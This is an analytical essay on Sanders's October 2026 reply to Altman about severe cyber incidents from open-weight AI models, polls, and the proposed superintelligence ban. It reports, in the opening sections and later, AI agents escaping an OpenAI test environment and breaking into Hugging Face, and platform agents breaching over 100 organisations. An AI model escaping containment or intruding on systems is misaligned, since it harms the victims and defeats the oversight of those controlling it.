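# Bernie Sanders's October 2026 reply to Sam Altman on AI cyberattacks and his call for a ban

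## The exchange between Altman and Sanders, and the terms it uses

On 12 October 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders replied on X to Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI. A week earlier Altman had told Vanity Fair that society would have to accept some fairly severe cyber incidents from openly published AI models in return for the freedom those models bring. Sanders wrote that Americans would not accept a severe AI cyberattack in exchange for liberty. He demanded a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, which roughly means AI that outstrips human ability. Some headlines shortened this to a ban on AI, which is much broader than what he asked for.

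Sanders has represented Vermont in the Senate since 2007. He is an independent and a democratic socialist who usually works with the Democrats, and he sought their presidential nomination in 2016 and 2020. He objects that a few very rich men control AI and, by their own account, do not fully understand it. He does not object to AI itself, and said in the CBS News interview *Bernie Sanders says the potential danger of AI is "probably greater" than nuclear weapons* that he uses it for research and expects real benefits in healthcare.

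Altman is one of those men. He co-founded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in 2015, with Elon Musk as his co-chair, according to TheWrap. OpenAI began as a non-profit and is now a for-profit business. In late September 2026 it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

### From the July breach to the October posts

The events behind the exchange began in July 2026, when AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the company's test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Altman later said the episode had caused OpenAI's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Sanders took the breach as proof that AI companies were losing control. In August he sent a letter asking Altman and the heads of Anthropic and Meta to stop AI development,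 as reported in Libertatea's *„Opriți dezvoltarea AI. Nu este prea târziu să evităm dezastrul!”*. Sanders (2026) retold the breach for a general audience in *Pause AI Development NOW* on 3 September.

That same day he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their plan for a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*, published by the progressive news site Common Dreams, treated the bill as already introduced, while Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, presented it as a proposal. Walker's description fits the later record better, since Sanders told CBS News on 15 September that he would introduce the bill the following week, and it was formally introduced on 23 September.

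In between, the heads of the AI companies had begun to ask for a slower pace. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival and the maker of the Claude models, resigned publicly and warned that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons, according to Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'*. AI was increasingly speeding up the building of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what test systems could do once they escaped. Altman and Musk said they agreed, but President Donald Trump dismissed the worries as a hoax.

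By the start of October, Altman and Sanders had both spoken in favour of slowing down, and OpenAI had endorsed the idea of a government mechanism for it. They disagreed over how far the law should go and who should be in charge. Sanders told CBS News that the executives could not regulate themselves.

The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document under which developers of the most capable models undertake to set up four layers of checks. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them:

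- internal controls that monitor what a model can do, including in cybersecurity, and keep it from breaking into other systems unintentionally
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reviewers' reports

Microsoft's chief executive and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign the accord. Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, found that it contains no new legal requirements but leaves room for laws later. Amodei signed and told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

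Reports disagree on whether Altman signed the accord. Common Dreams listed him as a signatory in its story on Sanders's first reply. Hindustan Times and The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* instead name Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman was giving the keynote at OpenAI's developer conference that day, so the signatory was almost certainly Brockman.

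Altman then gave two interviews, and Sanders replied to each. The interviews are easy to confuse because both contain the idea of accepting some harm. Politico released the earlier one on Sunday 4 October, in the first edition of its newsletter and podcast Decoded. According to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'*, the interviewer asked how OpenAI differed from Anthropic, and Altman replied that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. He was talking about AI in general, and *Sam Altman says the world should accept ‘some bad things’* (Sunil, 2026) notes that he ruled out catastrophic risks and loss of control. Sanders replied on 5 October, asking Altman which bad things he had in mind.

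The Vanity Fair interview also came out on 5 October. In it, according to Infobae's *Hace cosas que no entendemos y no sabemos cómo detenerla* (2026), Altman made a narrower claim, which concerned only cyber incidents and only open models, the kind their makers give away. Sanders's post of 12 October responds to this claim. It quotes the sentence about severe cyber incidents and leaves out the Politico phrase about bad things. Anyone who reads the post as a reply to Politico will wrongly think that Altman was asking the public to tolerate cyberattacks from all AI, including OpenAI's.

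In the first week of December, Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" and repeated both demands, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using enormous quantities of text and other data. Once training ends, anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

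Whether a model is closed or open-weight depends on what its developer does with the file. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers and answers users' requests from there, so it can watch the traffic, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file. SiliconANGLE defines such models as ones that people can share, download, modify and run on independent infrastructure. The developer then cannot see what users do or recall the copies. Users do not need anyone's permission, and this is the liberty Altman was talking about.

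Altman and Sanders both use the term "open source", which in ordinary software means that programmers publish the human-readable code. Many AI developers who publish their models' weights don't publish their training data or methods, so "open-weight" is the more precise term.

Kimi K3 shows how large openly released models have become. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched it on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Anyone may download them, but running the model at full size requires a rack of specialised chips. A criminal group with money could rent those chips, while someone with only a laptop would have to use a smaller model.

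OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, and TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* counts only two open-weight models from the company. Yet OpenAI joined more than thirty companies and organisations in signing a letter that asked policymakers not to restrict open weights. Anthropic declined to sign the letter. Altman's remark about incidents from open models therefore referred mostly to other companies' products. One of those companies, Moonshot, did not sign the White House accord.

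### AI agents and cyberattacks

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a command line (a text window for giving a computer direct instructions). Whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops, an agent repeatedly takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, without a person approving each one. AI now does most of its useful office work this way. The method also suits hacking, which consists largely of trying things that fail.

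In the simplest sense, a cyberattack is accessing or damaging a computer without permission. American prosecutors already work with roughly this idea. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, and specifically covers the use of AI agents to take data.

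Many attacks start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. The attacker finds the flaw, or reads about one that someone else found, and writes an exploit, which is code that uses it. Once inside, the attacker looks for passwords and for routes to more valuable machines. Finally, the attacker does the damage by stealing records, locking files for ransom, or switching off equipment. Some attackers get in without a software flaw, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password.

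Defenders respond to a vulnerability with a patch, a corrected version of the software that protects only those who install it. BolNews' *Sam Altman* describes a case from the autumn involving PHP, a programming language behind millions of websites. AI-assisted research found critical flaws in PHP and developers rushed out updates, but sites that had not yet updated stayed exposed to anyone who could write an exploit. Altman, speaking at Stanford's business school around the same time, said that fixing bugs one at a time would no longer be enough and that defenders would need AI of their own.

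"AI cyberattack" can mean that a person uses a model to attack somebody faster or better, or that AI agents break into a system nobody told them to attack while pursuing another task. The exchange between Altman and Sanders shifts from one meaning to the other. Open weights matter most in the first case, because a developer who keeps the weights private can monitor use and refuse requests, which is a real obstacle to misuse. Publishing the weights removes it. The Hugging Face breach was the second kind of attack, by a model whose weights OpenAI had never released. It is good evidence that AI agents can hack, but it doesn't illustrate well what Altman was asking people to accept.

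### Superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, though people differ over how far and in how many fields. CBS News, in explaining Sanders's plan, described it as AI that is smarter than humans and able to escape their control. The bill defines it as a system that either exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the federal government. The ban could therefore cover a narrow system that was dangerous enough, even if it didn't outperform people at most things.

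The pause is a separate measure. It would stop the development of advanced AI, which includes more than superintelligence, but only until federal safety standards exist.

Since September the American government has used nearly the same term, "super intelligence", to mean artificial intelligence in general. Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that the country should adopt the term because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. A week later, on the day of the accord, he signed an order that made the change official, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Federal departments must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy papers.

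Donald Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. That definition includes spam filters. The text of the order appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The White House said it changed the name because the old one undersells what the technology can do. Hindustan Times attributed the change to public relations, at a time when 71% of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails on AI.

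The timing was awkward for Sanders because, six days after he introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, the executive branch adopted almost the same term for the whole field. In official language, a ban on "super intelligence" would therefore cover every chatbot and route planner in the country. The order has no legal effect on his bill, because it governs the executive branch's own documents, gives way to any definition that Congress enacts, and leaves existing statutes alone. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to write into law, so the official meaning could still change.

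Usage remains inconsistent. In early December, Giella found both terms on the websites of the State Department and the Department of Energy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, promised that Congress would reserve "SI" for language models that have reached superintelligence or come close to it.

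## Altman's case for accepting some cyberattacks

Altman argued for open-weight models in a two-part interview with Mark Guiducci, the editor of Vanity Fair. He started from a prediction that many of his critics share, that open models will cause a wave of cybersecurity problems, including some fairly severe incidents. In *Altman深度访谈*, a long account of the interview on a Chinese financial news site, 赵 wrote "tsunami" instead of "wave". Reports in other languages, including Spider's Web's *Szef OpenAI mówi o sobie jak o zbawcy ludzkości* (2026), use "wave", which is probably closer to what Altman said.

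### From open models to severe incidents

Some people in the industry want to ban open models so that attackers cannot use them to break into entire systems. According to Infobae, Altman told Guiducci that he disagreed because he thought a ban would do more harm in the long run. He bases this view on a forecast about how people will use AI and a fear of what happens when only a few companies control it.

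Altman predicts that most people will use AI well. The New Republic's *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?* quotes him as saying in the interview that putting it "in the hands of everyone" will do "tremendously more good than bad". He compared the technology to fire and electricity. The forecast is harder to make for cyberattacks than for most uses of AI, because one competent criminal can lock the files of a hundred hospitals, even if well-meaning users outnumber criminals by thousands to one. A large majority of well-meaning users therefore doesn't show that the total good will exceed the total harm, as Altman's case requires.

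Altman also fears concentrated power. According to Spider's Web, he told Guiducci that part of the technology world had wanted a small group of specialists to keep the most advanced AI and decide how everyone else could use it. He called this a vision of benevolent dictators. He described two ways AI could go disastrously wrong. A serious accident could let an AI system slip out of control, leaving society unable to stop it, or a few companies or countries could use AI to gather enormous power. He said OpenAI was taking a pragmatic middle way between the two. He conceded that some people use talk of human extinction as an excuse for concentrating power, but he considers the danger real.

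The case for open weights depends mostly on this fear of concentrated power. Closed models could give everyone access to AI. ChatGPT is closed, and almost anybody with an internet connection can use it. Open weights also make users independent of the developer, which matters more the worse one expects closed developers to behave. Someone who trusts competition and ordinary law to restrain them has much less reason to accept severe cyberattacks in exchange for that independence.

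Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as its head of Strategic Futures, sounded less sure than Altman in July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Ball described open development as a risk that makes AI "ungovernable". He said he might be fine with open weights at K3's level of added risk, but he was surprised that the Chinese state allowed it. On that view, whether to publish a model depends on how dangerous it is. Altman's argument for accepting some incidents in exchange for liberty needs a similar threshold, because published models will keep getting better at hacking.

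### Air travel and acceptable risk

Altman defended tolerating some harm by comparing AI to air travel. He said that every industry weighs safety against costs and benefits, and that some aircraft still crash despite very strict government regulation. Few people stop flying because of this. By this reasoning, it would be odd to demand zero cyberattacks from AI when society does not demand zero accidents from airlines.

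The comparison works better for closed models than for open ones. Regulators must approve a type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and they can ground the whole fleet when something goes wrong, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. The crashes that society tolerates are the ones that happen despite these controls. OpenAI could similarly withdraw a dangerous closed model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been published. Also, most people who die in air crashes chose to board, while a patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack had no say in whether someone published the model used in it.

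Some of the rules Altman favours resemble aviation's. He told Vanity Fair that regulation was not a binary question, and Exame's *Altman diz que o mundo deve aceitar 'coisas ruins' da IA* (2026) lists the safeguards he mentioned: openness about incidents, learning from accidents, standards that a model must meet before release, and a liability regime. He also wants testing to begin during training, since models can now break out of their test environments. On 6 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* that Altman had said OpenAI would disclose more incidents in which its models had acted without permission, though none as severe as those already public. OpenAI was still reporting on itself, whereas in aviation independent investigators usually establish what went wrong and publish it.

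Altman said that the political process, not technology companies alone, should decide how much risk is acceptable. He called the White House accord a good start but far from enough, 赵 reported. If Congress weighed the benefits of open models against the attacks and voted to restrict those models, or voted for Sanders's bill, it would be making the kind of decision he asked for. The principle also fits poorly with how developers release open models today. Moonshot published K3's weights without consulting American voters, and no later vote can recall them.

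### The limit Altman set in the Politico interview

Altman had made a broader version of this argument to Brendan Bordelon of Politico. *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he saw "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he understood people who think AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it" and hand out the benefits, but he called that a "completely unacceptable trade-off".

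Altman said OpenAI prefers a lighter touch, which means accepting that some bad things will happen "as society figures out the resilience", as quoted by Common Dreams. He would refuse a bargain that guaranteed no major hacks, misuse or scams, because he thinks people will do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad. Teknófilo's *Sam Altman defiende aceptar riesgos de la IA* explains the underlying idea that rules strict enough to stop every abuse would also stop many legitimate uses. In security work, for example, a request to find flaws in code may come from the programmer who maintains it or from someone planning to break in, and the wording can be identical.

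However, Altman does not accept "really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control over AI. He thinks developers may have to slow down if safety measures fail to keep pace with the most capable models.

Altman would apply the strictest rules to frontier models, the most advanced at any given time. He told Politico that he would not support licensing for models one or two generations behind, although he admitted that they could cause problems too. Many open-weight models would therefore be exempt. Ball judged in July that K3 was about as good at coding with agents as the best public models from the start of the year. The exemption would also cover more capable models as the frontier advances. A model that is two generations old in 2028 may be better at hacking than any model available in 2026, but it would still need no licence under Altman's rule. A limit based on capability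 would avoid this problem.

Anthropic disputed the contrast. A spokesperson told Politico that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*. Mediafax's *Sam Altman, directorul OpenAI* added that Amodei wants rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. That aim is hard to reconcile with a single laboratory keeping AI for itself. Exame noted that Altman had described the single laboratory as a danger, and that Anthropic had not announced it as a goal.

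OpenAI and Anthropic had moved closer. When Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, he also promised outside testers the same access as OpenAI's staff. OpenAI had also begun to support stricter state laws than it had accepted before, according to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, and its lobbyists backed a bipartisan House bill that would put independent safety evaluators inside the leading AI companies. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) is therefore misleading when it describes Altman as pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower development. The companies differ more clearly over open weights, as their split over the industry letter showed.

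Altman had made a similar argument about liberty before October. In June, Amodei had warned that Anthropic's Mythos model posed "very real risks" to cybersecurity and could damage banks and infrastructure in the wrong hands. On David Senra's podcast in August, Altman described people so nervous about such dangers that they think "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety", as TechRadar quoted him. He disagreed with them, according to SiliconANGLE. In October he added that keeping that liberty would mean accepting severe cyber incidents.

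### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

Altman could point to a recent case in which OpenAI put safety ahead of access. The company held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. Teknófilo reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch, while 赵 called it a pause. Spider's Web's account fits both descriptions, saying that OpenAI had decided not to release the model in its planned form and wanted to prepare a version it could offer widely with more confidence. Altman told Guiducci that the model was prone to accidents. He said that a year earlier a company could reasonably have released a slightly unsafe model and expected nothing too bad to happen, but that this was no longer true. He added that OpenAI had paused training several times before so that safety research could catch up.

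The decision supports Altman's claim that he takes catastrophic risks seriously, since OpenAI gives up revenue and prestige by holding back a new model. It is less relevant to open models, because a developer that plans to publish weights can also run tests and change its mind, but only before publication, and Altman has no say over what Moonshot tests. OpenAI also both wrote the safety standard and judged whether its model met it.

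David Robinson, who worked on the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's product launches, resigned around the start of October and said the company's culture was broken. He thought OpenAI and its competitors were moving too fast and relying on trial and error, which becomes more dangerous as systems grow more powerful, according to the Russian report *«Смиритесь»* (2026). His criticism applies directly to Altman's hope that society will become resilient by living through some bad things, because people can learn from their mistakes only if they can recover from them.

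### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation with invented figures shows why the size of the worst attack matters so much. Suppose that open models cause ten severe incidents a year and that each costs $1 billion. Suppose also that they bring a 1% yearly chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. The expected yearly costs are:

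- severe incidents: 10 × $1 billion = $10 billion
- disaster: 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

The disaster's expected cost is ten times as high, even though in most years it does not happen. With a yearly chance of 1%, the chance of at least one such disaster over a decade would be almost 10%. The two expected costs would be equal if the yearly chance were 0.1%, and nobody can reliably tell 0.1% from 1% for an event that has never happened.

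Altman's trade looks easy to accept if the disaster is left out, because open models would only have to bring slightly more than $10 billion in benefits, and $10 billion is less than 0.01% of the world's yearly output. Including the disaster raises the threshold to more than $110 billion. Open models may well bring that much, but people can reasonably refuse a 1% yearly risk of ruin even if the benefits exceed the losses on average.

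Altman could object that the calculation leaves out the danger of concentrated power. If banning open models raised the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe from concentrated power by one percentage point, the ban would add $100 billion a year in expected costs and cancel most of its savings. He could also say that only the risk that open models add should count, because criminals misuse closed models too. If nine-tenths of the 1% risk remained after a ban, the ban would save $10 billion a year in expected disaster costs instead of $100 billion.

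Whether Altman's argument allows publishing open models depends on whether the worst attack they could cause is one of the bad things he accepts or one of the catastrophes he rejects. His own examples leave this unclear. He told Politico that he would not give up AI's benefits for a guarantee against major hacks, which implies that even large attacks are acceptable. But when he described loss of control to Vanity Fair, he imagined an AI system that escapes, does damage across the internet and never comes back under society's control. That would also be a cyberattack, and if an open model could cause it, Altman's own limit would rule out publishing that model, whatever freedom it offered. Accepting attacks in return for AI's benefits is much easier to defend if open models can cause only thefts, ransom demands and temporary outages.

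### Critics and Altman's answers

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, which was already suing OpenAI, wrote on X that he would not let a handful of tech oligarchs decide this for everyone. Altman agrees in principle, since he wants the political process to set the acceptable level of risk. But Congress had not set one, so each developer chose its own whenever it released a model.

Adam Carlson, the founder of Zenith Polls, complained that Altman talked about "accepting bad things" without specifying what he meant. Altman had mentioned hacks and scams, but "bad things" could range from a scam to a catastrophe. Patrick Gaspard of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, said that AI executives do not know the limits of what they are unleashing. His objection is harder to answer, because Altman is asking the public to accept harm that he cannot estimate. If the invented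 figures above are any guide, most of that harm could come from an event whose probability nobody knows.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the AI industry, said Altman was openly admitting that the public should bear the consequences so that he and his peers could become rich and powerful. Digi24's *Sam Altman spune că lumea trebuie să accepte și „lucruri rele”* reported the remark. The New Republic argued more calmly that AI executives have a financial interest in how society weighs good against bad. Altman told Vanity Fair that he holds no direct equity in OpenAI but wished he had taken some, and that the company's mission would come before its shareholders if the two conflicted. He had said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid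 AI safety concerns* (2026).

These answers do not remove his interest in the outcome, because running a company worth more than a trillion dollars brings power with or without shares. But a person with an interest can still make a sound argument. Marcus has a stronger point about who bears the losses. Companies that sell AI collect much of the gain, while the victims of an attack bear the losses unless the law makes someone compensate them.

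OpenAI could also profit from the attacks by selling protection against them. In the Vanity Fair interview, Altman said he expected the coming problems to arise from rivals' open models and suggested that OpenAI could help its customers defend themselves, Digi24 reported. AppleInsider's *Sam Altman needs to put up or shut up about AI hacking* (2026) had made a related complaint in August, accusing AI companies of calling for a public effort against a hacking problem that they had all enabled. But Altman opposed a ban on open-weight models, which are cheap competition for ChatGPT, even though the ban could be worth more to OpenAI than extra sales of security tools.

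OpenAI's recent record made his request harder to accept. About a week before the interviews, the company disclosed that agents built on its platform had broken into or damaged more than 100 organisations. It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to find out how far the damage went, according to Dnews. OpenAI's control over its platform did not prevent these incidents, which weakens the case for treating open models as the main danger. The incidents also give people a reason to doubt OpenAI's judgement when it asks them to tolerate more attacks.

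Altman returned to the subject in an interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published on 29 October as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). Discussing the PHP flaws, Altman said that as people use AI to examine more of the internet's code, they will find "many more serious vulnerabilities than we expect". Collison pointed out that the models' hacking skill had not simply emerged by itself, and asked whether it had been a mistake to train it through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training rewards its successes. Altman granted that people could fairly wonder "who asked for this?" He did not concede that the industry's case was wrong, but said one of his big disappointments was that the industry had not done "a great job of explaining" why the potential downside was worth it.

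Altman also explained in more detail how society might become resilient. He agreed with Collison's suggestion that changing the architecture of software would be a more durable fix than repairing bugs. He expects engineers to use AI to rebuild routers, operating systems and applications, which would have seemed insane two years earlier because there was too much code to write. If they succeed, severe incidents could be temporary. But attackers can download open models now, and organisations with old software and little money will probably be the last to replace it.

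## What Sanders wrote in reply

Sanders's post of 12 October is about 240 words long and makes several independent arguments. He refuses Altman's trade on the public's behalf, asks whether it covers three disasters, accuses the AI companies of using liberty as a cover for profit, and warns that they have to obey the law. He then demands a pause and a ban. Someone could agree with the warning about the law, for example, and still think open-weight models are worth the attacks they bring.

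### The refusal

After "No, Mr. Altman", Sanders writes, "We won't accept a severe AI cyberattack in exchange for liberty." He was repeating Altman's word "liberty", which appears in the English text of the post and in the headline of Benzinga's *Bernie Sanders Hits Back at Sam Altman* (2026), published the next day. Some reports have "freedom", which probably comes from translation, since Spanish and French use one word for both.

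The sensible reading of this sentence is that Sanders rejects a policy that makes severe attacks more likely. Nobody can reject the attacks themselves, because criminals would go on attacking hospitals and banks with closed models, or without AI, even if every open model disappeared tomorrow. On this reading, he is saying that Altman cannot accept the risk on everybody else's behalf. That claim needs either evidence that most Americans would turn the trade down or the principle that elected politicians should decide. Altman had already granted the principle in the Vanity Fair interview, so the dispute is about what the public wants.

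### The 74% figure and other polls

Sanders cites one figure as evidence, that "74% of the American people don't trust Big Tech Oligarchs," and doesn't name the pollster. Judging by its timing and subject, the source is probably Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published on 30 September, although its headline results concern other questions. In that survey, 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

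Sanders also omits the poll's question, dates and sample size. Without the question, readers cannot tell whether respondents were judging technology companies, the men who run them or AI executives in particular. A pollster would be unlikely to use "Big Tech Oligarchs," one of Sanders's stock phrases, because it invites a hostile answer.

The figure is still plausible. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026) reported that in July fewer than one in five Americans said they trusted Big Tech to manage the development and deployment of AI. In August, CNBC asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 about nine executives, and 69% did not trust Altman to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins's *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (2026) reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%. In December, the Pew Research Center also found that few Americans trusted technology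 leaders to serve the public interest, according to Ludwig's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026). The questions differed, but distrust was widespread in all three surveys.

It is less clear that this distrust helps Sanders. People who think Altman is irresponsible have a reason to want laws that restrain him, but they also have a reason to want open-weight models, which he cannot monitor or switch off. Altman argues for these models by citing the danger of leaving AI to a few companies, so a public that distrusts those companies might find his argument persuasive.

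Polls about policy are more relevant. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults in the four days to 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI but not to stop it. The best result for Sanders came from a poll on his own proposal, in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with pausing AI development until guardrails exist and banning superintelligence, Common Dreams reported in September.

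Sanders also chose a subject that worries people. In an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but half said it was good for them personally. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people in his university's poll worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

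Based on these figures, Sanders can fairly say that most Americans distrust the executives and want AI to slow down. But none of the figures measures how many people would accept severe cyberattacks to keep open-weight models legal, so he is guessing when he says Americans wouldn't, though he may well be right.

### What the quotation leaves out

Sanders quotes Altman on a coming "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" and on having to "just accept some fairly severe cyber incidents" from open models. The Spanish and Polish reports of the interview used the weaker "wave", while 赵's Chinese account used "tsunami", which is closer to Altman's phrase.

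Sanders's quotation skips a passage in which Altman rejected a ban on open models. According to Infobae, Altman said he did not think a ban was the price of liberty. 赵 adds that Altman was willing to see some things go wrong so that many people could own and use the technology. Sanders's post includes what Altman would accept, but leaves out what he meant by liberty and the fact that he was arguing against a ban.

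Sanders's cut makes Altman's claim look more arbitrary than it was, but it does not reverse his meaning. Altman did say society would have to accept severe incidents, and Sanders kept the words that limit the claim to open models.

Sanders also leaves out Altman's statement to Politico that he would not accept really catastrophic risks. Sanders was quoting a different interview and didn't have to include every qualification from this one, but he had replied to the Politico interview a week earlier. In the Vanity Fair interview that Sanders quotes, Altman also named loss of control as a disaster to avoid, according to Spider's Web. Part of the answer to Sanders's question, "What do you mean by that?", was therefore already public.

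It was only part of the answer, because Altman's limit describes what he is willing to tolerate and does not bind other developers. One of them could release an open model that causes a catastrophe Altman would not have accepted.

### The post of 5 October

The missing limit is a bigger fault in Sanders's earlier post. On Monday 5 October he shared a clip of the Politico interview and asked which "bad things" people should accept. The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* (2026) lists the possibilities he raised: tens of millions of lost jobs, a mass surveillance state, a mental health crisis among children, a global financial crisis and mass extinction. He ended by demanding a pause and did not mention a ban.

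Altman had said in the same interview that he would not accept catastrophic risks, which include "mass extinction." Sanders's other suggestions were fairer, since Altman had not said whether he would accept job losses or surveillance.

The clip may also have left out Altman's reason. The News International quotes his sentence as ending with the benefit of the technology, but Common Dreams quotes a longer version that continues "and people having the agency". Either the clip or the newspaper cut the part about people keeping control over their own use of AI.

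By 12 October Sanders had a more specific remark to attack, and his reply was more specific too. Of his five earlier suggestions, he repeated only the financial crisis, which he now presented as the result of a hack.

### Banks, hospitals and nuclear plants

Sanders asks three questions, all beginning "Should we accept". One is about a global financial breakdown after AI models hack the international banking system, and another is about patients who die because models hacked the power grid and the blackouts shut hospitals. The last is about "another Chernobyl" at a hacked nuclear plant.

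Hardly anyone, including Altman, would answer yes, so the questions do not show what is wrong with his position. They count against open models only if AI models can cause such disasters, and the post contains no evidence about whether they can. Publishing a model's weights would also have to make the disasters noticeably more likely than they are with closed models alone, and the disasters would have to be among the "fairly severe" incidents that Altman wants society to accept.

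Sanders drops the word "open" here and writes only of "AI models" that hack into things. His questions therefore cover closed models too, including agents that break into a system without being told to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. The questions work better as an argument for pausing all advanced AI than as a reply to what Altman said about open models.

Yet Sanders does press Altman on something he left vague, because Altman named no upper limit for a "fairly severe" incident. Altman would presumably consider a worldwide banking collapse or a reactor accident catastrophic and therefore unacceptable. A hospital blackout that kills several hundred patients is a harder case for him, because it is far worse than a scam but far short of the end of civilisation. He has not said whether he would accept such a blackout or, if not, how society could keep open models and avoid it.

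### The charge about motive

Sanders then writes that Americans will not accept disaster for "the liberty of making Big Tech Oligarchs even richer and more powerful". Altman had used "liberty" to mean the liberty of people who use open models, but Sanders uses it to mean the liberty of companies to make money.

Sanders's charge works against Altman's remark only if open models enrich the people Sanders calls oligarchs. Open models are free and compete with ChatGPT, but a company can profit from one by selling what people need to run it. On 1 December Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, unveiled an open-weight model called Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, alongside a new chip for AI work. He invited people to run the model on their own hardware or on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service (Phillips 2026, *Call Me A Radical*). Few people own hardware that can run a model of that size, so many will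 rent hardware, some of them from Amazon. Sanders's charge therefore fits Amazon's open model better than it fits OpenAI, which sells access to closed models.

### The warning about the law

Sanders then warns that the law applies to everyone who makes an AI model, "open-source or not". If their products commit crimes or cause disasters, he writes, "we will hold you accountable for breaking the law".

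Altman could agree with most of this, since he has asked for a liability regime himself. The warning has force only if a law makes a developer responsible for what its model does, or for what a stranger does with it, and if a court can enforce that law against the developer. Both conditions are uncertain for a company like Moonshot, which is in Beijing and cannot see who uses the weights it has published.

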